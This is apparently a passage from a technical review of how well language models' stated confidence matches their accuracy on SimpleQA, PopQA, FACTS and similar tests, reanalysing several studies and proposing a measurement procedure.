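Chhikara measured stated confidence for nine models on SimpleQA and two older sets, FaVIQ and TriviaQA. Each model answered every question twice, once freely and once with four options. The options were the right answer and three plausible wrong ones, called distractors, written by GPT-4o mini. The prompt told the model that one of the options was correct. These are five of the results on SimpleQA:

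| Model | Right, free answer | ECE, free answer | Right, four options | ECE, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 0.450 | 73.4% | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 0.612 | 65.4% | 0.165 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% | 0.760 | 55.8% | 0.239 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 0.750 | 47.4% | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 0.799 | 44.6% | 0.367 |

The first two columns quantify the kind of overconfidence that OpenAI's plots show, though Chhikara's prompt was longer and included examples. Chhikara interprets the drop in ECE as evidence that showing a model alternatives makes it less overconfident. The idea comes from the psychological finding that people become less sure of a view when they consider its opposite.

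GPT-4o's results don't support this interpretation well. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its free answers had a mean confidence of about 80%. With options, its mean confidence must have been between 70% and 77%, because the gap between mean confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE. Its confidence therefore fell by roughly 10 points at most, while its accuracy rose by 38 points. The ECE fell mainly because the options made the test easier, which brought accuracy closer to confidence.

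Even a model that knows nothing gets about 25% of the questions right when it can choose from four options. Options can also remind a model of a fact it could not otherwise recall. Giving the model options can't correct a chatbot's confidence in ordinary use, because someone would need to know the right answer to include it. Mei and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models for their five best guesses and a confidence in each. They found that the choice of prompt made much less difference for reasoning models than for others.

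On TriviaQA, adding options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 89.7% to 95.6% but also raised its ECE from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the options inflated its confidence, but that can't be the whole explanation, because overconfidence can contribute no more to ECE than the share of wrong answers. That share was 4.4%, so nearly half of the 0.083 must come from underconfidence. The examples in the prompt may be responsible, since even "Paris" as the capital of France had a confidence of only 91 in them.

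### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning might improve calibration by giving a model time to detect that it is guessing. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on SimpleQA and FreshQA, which includes questions with false premises. The study compared ordinary models with related models trained to reason at length, either on examples of reasoning or through further reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. All the models had to reason step by step and then state a confidence.

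| Model | Type of training | Right on SimpleQA | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Ordinary instructions | 6.0% | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Examples of reasoning | 5.7% | 0.719 | 0.613 |
| DeepCoder 14B | Examples, then reinforcement learning | 5.3% | 0.705 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ordinary instructions | 21.4% | 0.515 | 0.695 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 29.7% | 0.324 | 0.705 |

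The small reasoning models were worse calibrated than the ordinary one, while DeepSeek R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek V3. R1's AUROC was only 0.01 higher than V3's, so its percentages were hardly better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only on the questions each model attempted, and these differed between models. On SimpleQA and FreshQA together, the ordinary 14B model declined 1,136 questions, and the two reasoning models of that size declined 102 and 103. This could have explained the difference in ECE, so the researchers also compared the models on questions that all three had attempted. The ordinary model's ECE was 0.598, and the reasoning models' were 0.692 and 0.684, so refusals don't explain the gap.

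The small reasoning models correctly answered less than 3% of the extra questions they attempted, with ECEs of about 0.7. Their mean confidence in these answers must therefore have been around 70%.

Asking for a model's confidence after it has answered, instead of together with the answer, can reverse a comparison between models. When Zeng and colleagues moved the confidence question to a second turn, R1's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551 while V3's fell from 0.515 to 0.500, so R1 went from being the better calibrated of the two to the worse.

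### Asking a model to find flaws in its reasoning

Mei and colleagues tested a more demanding review, in which a model first answered a question and stated its confidence. A new session then received the model's reasoning and gave a new confidence without changing the answer. They tried three prompts for the second session. The first asked neutrally for a confidence, the second asked the model to find flaws in the reasoning first, and the third did the same but hid the original confidence.

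In one example, the question was when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned Richard Serra to make a splash piece. The model reasoned from Serra's age and early career and answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct answer was 1969. The review identified the answer as guesswork and lowered the confidence to 20%.

The tests covered SimpleQA and four sets of questions with fixed options: ARC-Challenge, GPQA, MMLU and StrategyQA. For the review, the researchers used only SimpleQA, GPQA and StrategyQA, on which the models were poorly calibrated. On SimpleQA, the neutral prompt raised the average ECE of o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while both prompts that asked for flaws lowered it. The increase fits the finding by Zeng and colleagues that R1's calibration got worse when they asked it to assess its confidence in a second turn.

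Review affected the models differently, which is not visible in the averages. It improved the calibration of o3-mini and R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, especially on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of Claude's answers with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled. Claude was the best calibrated model before review, so it had less room to improve, but that does not explain why its confidence rose.

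Asking a model to look for flaws may also lower its confidence in right and wrong answers alike. If the model is overconfident, this reduces ECE even if it finds no real mistakes. Mei and colleagues report average and worst-case calibration errors but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether the models got better at recognising their own errors.

Longer reasoning did not improve calibration on SimpleQA either. When Mei and colleagues let o3-mini and Claude reason for longer, average accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more. On questions that the models got wrong at every setting, their confidence rose as they reasoned for longer. A model that cannot recall a date may find more arguments for its guess, which can make it more confident without making the guess better.

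### Training for calibration

A prompt can only draw out what a model has already learned about its own reliability. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, to judge its own reliability. They trained it on about 17,000 maths problems, then tested it on SimpleQA without further training.

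They first rewarded answers using the stated thresholds and penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. The trained model's refusals hardly changed with the threshold, and it declined to answer too often even when mistakes carried no penalty.

Wu and colleagues then had the model write a confidence $p$ beside its answer and averaged its reward over hypothetical users whose confidence thresholds $t$ range from 0 to 1. If $p$ is at least $t$, the model earns 1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. If $p$ is below $t$, the model is treated as declining and earns $2t-1$, so answering is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above $t$. The average reward is $2p-p^2$ for a right answer and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $q^2 - (p-q)^2$. The model does best by stating $p = q$, as with the Brier score, but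 the $q^2$ term also rewards it for improving its answers, so it can't maximise its reward by giving bad answers with 0% confidence.

The table shows results on SimpleQA. Smoothed ECE replaces fixed bins with an average over answers of similar confidence, so its values are only roughly comparable with the ECEs above.

| Model | Right | Smoothed ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.561 |
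| Qwen3-4B after training | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.341 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.436 | 0.556 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.327 | 0.664 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.214 | 0.783 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.178 | 0.838 |

Wu and colleagues say that the small model's calibration error is similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small model is similar to Gemini on smoothed ECE, but similar to Grok 4 only on the Brier score, because Grok 4's smoothed ECE is much lower.

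Matching these two models is also a modest achievement in absolute terms. The trained model's accuracy and smoothed ECE imply a mean confidence of about 52%, but only about 5.8% of its answers were correct. If it had given every answer 5.8% confidence, its calibration error would have been zero and its Brier score about 0.055.

The rise in AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 is more impressive, because giving every answer the same confidence can't produce it. The model learned almost no new facts, yet its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones on a subject it had not trained on. If the test used all 4,326 questions, only about 250 answers were right, and the margin of error on this AUROC is about 0.04. The improvement is much larger than that margin, but the lead over Grok 4 is not. The result shows that training on maths can improve a model's confidence estimates on factual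 questions, but one small model is too little evidence for Wu and colleagues' claim to have proved that calibration is a skill independent of factual knowledge.

Li, He and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to state a confidence based on repeated samples. They trained on TriviaQA and CommonsenseQA and tested on those two and four other datasets, none of which was SimpleQA, PopQA or HaluEval. Average ECE fell from 25.4% to 6.4%, and average AUROC rose from 56.5% to 67.3%.

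Their training target differs from the chance of being right. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the target confidence is 25%, because the researchers want it to reflect the strength of the model's false belief. Ordinary calibration would require a confidence close to 0%. This target worked better than the plain share of right samples, with an ECE of 7.5% instead of 10.2% for Llama 3 on the two training subjects. But researchers who want a probability should check the stated confidence against accuracy, especially on questions that the model always gets wrong.

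### Stated confidence in newer models

GPT-5's results in the table above suggest that stated confidence on SimpleQA has improved since 2024, when every model OpenAI tested was clearly overconfident. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC close to chance even though it was more accurate than GPT-5, so a model that knows more does not automatically state its confidence better.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked AI agents using 2026 models to answer questions from evidence and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol rated nearly all its answers between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. Across the six companies compared, models routinely stated at least 90% confidence but were right far less often. Because the agents worked from evidence, we can learn little from their errors about closed-book recall, but the bunching of scores near 100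 is a common problem.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but a comparison with one person on 200 questions is weak evidence that models judge their confidence better than people do.

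### A procedure for measuring calibration

The number of questions limits what a calibration test can detect. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero, because chance makes the accuracy in each bin differ a little from the confidence. Using more bins raises the ECE further. The table gives the approximate ECE of a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, with equal numbers of answers in each bin. It also gives the 95% margin of error for an AUROC of 0.70.

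| Questions | ECE of a perfectly calibrated model, 10 bins | The same, 30 bins | AUROC margin, half right | AUROC margin, 6% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 4,326 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

The 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified are enough to detect the large errors of most models in this section. They are too few to show that an ECE of 0.03 is better than one of 0.05. A reasonable procedure is:

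1. **Choose the questions first.** Use all of SimpleQA or SimpleQA Verified, and give every model the same questions.
2. **Fix the prompt.** Ask for a best guess followed by a confidence from 0 to 100, in one reply. Publish the exact wording, the temperature and the amount of reasoning allowed.
3. **If the budget allows, measure answer frequency too.** Take 100 samples per question and group the answers by meaning. With only ten samples, the margin of error on a frequency of 50% is about 30 points.
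4. **Count the missing replies.** Report how many replies declined to answer or gave no usable number. Leaving them out without saying so can improve a model's results.
5. **Use ten bins with equal numbers of answers.** Keep answers with the same score together, even if this makes the bins unequal. Plot accuracy against confidence and show how many answers each bin contains.
6. **Find the ECE that chance alone would produce.** Keep the model's stated confidences, but mark each answer right or wrong at random with that probability. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the resulting ECEs with the measured one.
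7. **Calculate confidence intervals.** Draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate accuracy and AUROC. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the values give the interval. To compare two models, use the same draws for both and calculate the interval for the difference.
8. **Report accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and AUROC together.** A constant confidence can have an ECE of zero, so *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports AUROC.

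## How the choice of questions changes the measured calibration

Michael and colleagues found GPT-4o overconfident by 50 percentage points on logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 on a reading test. A calibration result therefore describes a model on one set of questions. Some of the overconfidence measured on SimpleQA may come from the rule OpenAI used to choose the questions.

### The same models on different tests

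Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing in advance to a plan of analysis. They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, five of them marketed as reasoning models. The six question sets were HaluEval, their own LifeEval, SciQ (school science), SAT-EN (reading passages from the American college entrance exam), BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) and LSAT-AR (logic puzzles from the law school entrance exam). Each cell in the table gives a model's accuracy, followed by its confidence minus its accuracy in percentage points.

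| Model | SciQ | SAT-EN | BoolQ | LSAT-AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97%, −5 | 93%, −14 | 85%, +8 | 36%, +50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97%, −5 | 99%, −16 | 84%, +8 | 45%, +26 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98%, −4 | 94%, −7 | 84%, +11 | 95%, +4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 98%, −15 | 98%, −22 | 86%, −3 | 97%, −15 |

Ten of the eleven models, all but the small Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident on both SciQ and SAT-EN. Across all the question sets, confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%, so Michael and colleagues conclude that models are overconfident on average. But that average depends on the mix of tests, and a study with more school science questions would have found less overconfidence.

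A test can be hard for one model and easy for another. GPT-4o solved 36% of the logic puzzles and was badly overconfident, while o3 solved 97% and was underconfident. But differences in accuracy don't fully explain differences in calibration. Ten of the eleven models were overconfident on BoolQ, although most of them answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, and o3 was underconfident on all four tests.

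The results on the logic puzzles are the least precise because Michael and colleagues dropped every puzzle for which any model gave an unusable reply, leaving only 86 of 230. The margin of error on GPT-4o's accuracy is about 10 points, which is far too small to explain a 50-point gap.

### Changing only the difficulty

These four tests differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. LifeEval, the test described earlier in which a model guesses a person's age at death, keeps the subject and format the same while varying the difficulty. The model states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and a wider range makes the task easier.

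Michael and colleagues score the guess with official US life tables instead of the death of one real person, so luck plays no part. For a guess of age $k$ and a range of $r$ years either way, the chance of being right is

$$P(k,r) = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person survives to age $i$ and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies before their next birthday. The best possible guess gives the highest chance of being right, and the difficulty of the question is 1 minus that chance.

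| Range | Mean confidence | True chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. Studies since the 1970s have found that people are also overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. On a straight line through the two rows of the table, confidence rises by 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in the chance of being right. On that line, the average model would look calibrated on a test where it got about 66% right, overconfident on harder tests and underconfident on easier ones. The BoolQ results show that this threshold differs on other tests.

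The models differed greatly in how far their confidence followed the difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty for each one. All but the smallest model made guesses that were close to the best possible, so a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changed and a slope near 0 means that it kept pace:

| Model | Slope |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.996 |
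| GPT-4o | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.327 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.092 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.053 |
| Average of six chat models | 0.732 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.168 |

Claude Haiku 3 was about 80% confident whether it had to be right to within one year or twenty. The reasoning models did much better, but some of them may have remembered the life tables. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the written reasoning behind every answer and found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better example because only one of its 751 replies showed strong signs. Its slope was 0.177 on the 692 replies with no sign of the tables, almost the same as before.

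Michael and colleagues describe the comparison of easy and hard tests as post hoc, and they switched to scoring LifeEval with true probabilities after writing their preregistered plan. Both details weaken the advantage of preregistration, although they disclose both and the switch was an improvement.

### How much of the effect is statistical

Even a perfectly calibrated model can show a hard-easy effect if researchers sort the questions into hard and easy using the same answers they are scoring. Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and 700 are right. If researchers call the 300 questions it missed "hard" and the other 700 "easy", the model looks overconfident by 70 points on the hard questions and underconfident by 30 on the easy ones.

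LifeEval avoids this problem because the range and the life tables set the difficulty, regardless of the model's answers. Comparing whole tests mostly avoids it too, because luck has little effect on a model's accuracy over hundreds of questions.

Noise in the confidence is harder to rule out. If a model has only a rough sense of how hard a question is, its confidence will stay closer to the average than its accuracy does, making its confidence too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones. The limits of the scale add to the effect, because a model that gets 97% right can be overconfident by at most 3 points but underconfident by up to 97.

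Michael and colleagues largely accept this explanation. They say the simplest account of the effect in people is regression to the mean, the statistical name for this pull towards the average, and they describe models' confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. They argue, though, that noise is not the only cause, because a model can lack relevant knowledge without detecting the gap. That is plausible for a test like SimpleQA, but LifeEval is poor evidence for it, because most of the uncertainty there comes from the natural spread of human lifespans, which the models have information about.

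Someone who relies on Claude Haiku 3's stated 80% confidence in a guess with a 10% chance of being right is misled, even if the overconfidence has a statistical cause. But that cause limits what we can conclude from comparing tests. If a model is overconfident by 40 percentage points on SimpleQA and by 5 on an easier trivia set, the difference in difficulty may be enough to explain the gap, so the model isn't necessarily worse at judging what it knows about SimpleQA's subjects.

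### Keeping the questions that models get wrong

SimpleQA's selection rule can create overconfidence, but it does not always do so. Wei and colleagues report that a trainer kept a question only if at least one of four replies from OpenAI's models was incorrect. Suppose a model answers 1,000 candidate questions at 90% confidence and has a 90% chance of being right each time it answers one, so it is perfectly calibrated. If all four replies come from this model, the probability that they are all right is $0.9^4$, or 65.6%, so the trainer discards about 656 questions and keeps about 344. The kept questions are no harder than the others, so when the model answers them again, it is still right 90% of the time.

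Now suppose the model always gets 900 of the questions right and the other 100 wrong. It is just as well calibrated over the 1,000 questions, but the trainer keeps only the 100 the model gets wrong. The model has 90% confidence and 0% accuracy on those.

Real models lie between these extremes. If $q$ is the chance of being right on a particular question, the expected accuracy on the kept questions is

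$$\frac{\sum q\,(1-q^4)}{\sum (1-q^4)}$$

with both sums taken over all the candidates. In every row of the table, the model is right on 90% of the 1,000 candidates and gives every answer 90% confidence:

| Chance of being right | Questions kept | Right when asked again | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 1,000 | 344 | 90% | 0 points |
| 99% on 500, 81% on 500 | 304 | 82% | 8 points |
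| 99% on 800, 54% on 200 | 215 | 61% | 29 points |
| 100% on 900, 0% on 100 | 100 | 0% | 90 points |

The bias is largest when a model makes the same mistakes every time, as it does when it has learned something false. It would also be larger if researchers scored the replies that the trainers had read instead of asking the model again. In the first row, only 71% of those replies to the kept questions are right, although the model's true accuracy on those questions is 90%.

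For a model that wasn't used to select the questions, the bias depends on how much its errors overlap with those of the models that were. In the last row's example, a second model could also have 90% confidence in every answer and miss 100 of the 1,000 questions. If it misses the same 100 as the first model, its accuracy on the kept questions is 0%. If it shares half of those errors, its accuracy is 50%. If its errors are unrelated to the first model's, about 10 of them fall among the 100 kept questions, so its accuracy is 90% and there is no bias.

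The size of SimpleQA's bias is unknown, because measuring it would require the questions that the trainers threw away. Anthropic's models also did badly on the finished set, which could mean that they share many errors with OpenAI's models or that the questions are too obscure for any model. Haas and colleagues added to the bias in SimpleQA Verified by favouring questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed.

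### Two other ways to choose questions

PopQA's questions were drawn at random from Wikidata facts, with well-known subjects more likely to be chosen. The draw did not depend on any model's answers, so PopQA does not have this selection bias. The earlier results show that models are still badly calibrated on it, and its ambiguous names and missing answers are unlikely to account for all of the error. Selection is therefore not the only reason models are poorly calibrated on obscure facts.

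Few people would ever ask about most random facts. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) instead built FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part of Google's FACTS suite, from questions in which many users had shown an interest, such as "kevin abstract hometown". Such questions tend to be about popular and therefore easy topics, so the researchers chose the least frequent topics among them.

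They then filtered the questions for difficulty in three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search tool, wrote a provisional answer to each question. The researchers kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer.
2. Five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered without search. The researchers kept only the questions that all five got wrong.
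3. Three people checked each remaining question and answer against the web. They corrected or discarded the faulty ones and also discarded any question for which they found no Wikipedia page.

This rule is much stricter than SimpleQA's. If five models each have an independent 90% chance of answering a question correctly, they will all miss it about once in 100,000 tries, so nearly all the questions that pass must be ones the models usually miss. A question with a false provisional answer would also pass the second step, because a model that gave the true answer would be marked wrong, so the human check is essential.

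Cheng and colleagues used open-weight models so that the filter would not count against the commercial models they planned to test, and they describe the filtering as unbiased. That is too strong, because models trained on similar web pages probably have some of the same gaps. But the commercial models do seem to have suffered less than they did from the selection of SimpleQA Verified:

| Model | SimpleQA Verified | FACTS Parametric |
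|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 55.7% |

The higher scores could also mean that users' questions are easier than those of OpenAI's trainers. FACTS Parametric reports how often models decline to answer but not how confident they are, so researchers studying calibration on it have to ask the models for their confidence.

### When a model has memorised the test

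Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, can hide overconfidence that the selection of questions would otherwise exaggerate. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which describes a search tool for very large text collections, identifies several ways this happens. Some tests take their questions from the web. Other tests and online quizzes reuse test questions, and blogs and papers print them as examples. In a large majority of the contaminated cases, the text contained both the question and its answer word for word.

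Some models reproduce test questions without being asked. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5-Base solved one problem from the programming test HumanEval and then wrote out the next, including a typo from the original. Another output continued with questions from the maths test GSM8K and their worked solutions. SimpleQA's published questions and answers can enter training data in the same ways, though neither example involves SimpleQA.

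An invented example shows the effect on calibration. A model answers 1,000 test questions with 90% confidence in each answer, and half of its answers are right. It then trains on text that contains the stored answers to 300 of the questions it missed, and now gives those answers with 100% confidence.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 0.50 |
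| After memorising 300 answers | 80% | 93% | 13 points | 0.69 |
| After, on new questions of the same kind | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 0.50 |

Learning 300 answers makes the model appear better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones on the contaminated test, although it has learned nothing about its own limits. AUROC does not correct for this, because it measures that same separation.

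Epoch AI warns on its benchmarking page that exposure to test questions can inflate any of its scores. It suspects such exposure in the case of Qwen3-Max-Instruct (details are in a separate note). This is a good reason to leave that model out of calibration comparisons on SimpleQA Verified, but it does not prove that the developer deliberately trained on the questions.

SimpleQA's wrong stored answers offer one way to check whether a model has memorised the test. A model that has memorised it should repeat those answers with high confidence, as MiMo repeated the typing error, while a model that learned its facts from many sources should often disagree with them. Repeating a wrong answer is not conclusive evidence of memorisation, because the model could have learned the mistake from the web page that misled the trainers.

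Private questions test for contamination more directly. FACTS Parametric has 1,052 public questions and 1,052 private ones, and a contaminated model should do better on the public half. For a model that gets about 60% right, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than roughly 4 percentage points. Researchers could also compare overconfidence on the two halves.

### Other subjects and longer answers

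Good calibration on one subject is weak evidence of good calibration on another. In the study by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4o had a lower ECE than Gemini 2.5 Pro on BoolQ (0.08 against 0.15) but a far higher one on the logic puzzles (0.50 against 0.01). Across the eleven models, the correlation between calibration errors on the two tests, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.02. Much of this mismatch arises because the puzzles were easy for some models and very hard for others.

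Training may carry over between subjects better than these figures suggest, at least in teaching a model to rank its answers by reliability. The small model that Wu and colleagues trained on maths problems also got better at ranking its SimpleQA answers this way, though it stayed far too confident in them.

There is less evidence about long answers, and it is harder to tell whether a model's confidence refers to each claim or to the whole reply. If a reply makes 20 independent claims and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 12%. A model could be perfectly calibrated on single facts and still mislead a user who applied its 90% confidence to the whole reply.

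In the FACTS suite's test of long answers about images, one wrong detail can make a whole reply count as inaccurate. In one example, a model described a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet and included all four essential facts. But it said the artist's signature in the bottom corner was white, when it is black, so the reply counted as inaccurate.

Accuracy on short questions is at best a moderate guide to accuracy on longer tasks. The rank correlation between FACTS Parametric and the image test, calculated from Cheng and colleagues' results for 15 models, is 0.54. Between FACTS Parametric and a test of long answers based on a supplied document, it is 0.28, which could be due to chance with so few models. o3 came fourth on the closed-book questions of FACTS Parametric and fourteenth on the document test. The image and document tests also require vision or reading, so they differ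 from FACTS Parametric in more than answer length, and none of the results include the models' confidence.

Wu and colleagues come closest to testing calibration within a long answer. They had their small model give a confidence for each step of a maths solution and flag the doubtful steps. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong content improves, on a logarithmic scale, when doubtful content is left out of the count. On hard maths problems, the model scored 0.183 for single steps, compared with 0.019 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When it withheld whole answers instead, it scored 0.806, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5.

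The two kinds of score are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that finding the faulty step is harder than doubting the whole answer. The model's training labels showed only whether the final answer was right, not whether each step was. Results may differ for biographies or medical advice, because their claims depend on each other less than the steps of a proof do.

### Separating the model from the questions

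Researchers can reduce these problems by testing each model on at least one easy set and one hard set, with the same prompt. A model that is overconfident on both generally overstates its confidence. If it is overconfident only on the hard set, its confidence probably doesn't fall enough as questions get harder, and lowering all its confidence scores by the same amount would worsen its calibration on the easy set.

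Every calibration figure should also be reported with the model's accuracy. Suppose two models each average 80% confidence on SimpleQA, and one gets 40% right and the other 70%. The second looks much better calibrated, but perhaps only because it knows more. A fairer comparison would use questions on which the two have similar accuracy, such as PopQA questions about famous subjects for the weaker model and about less famous ones for the stronger. Researchers should group the questions by page views, because grouping them by whether the models answered correctly creates a hard-easy effect of its own.

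A calibration test should include at least some questions chosen without looking at any model's errors. These can come from PopQA, or researchers can write new questions and keep them all. Researchers who filter for difficulty should also measure calibration on a random sample of the rejected questions. That sample, together with the number of questions rejected, is enough to estimate what the model's calibration would have been without the filter.
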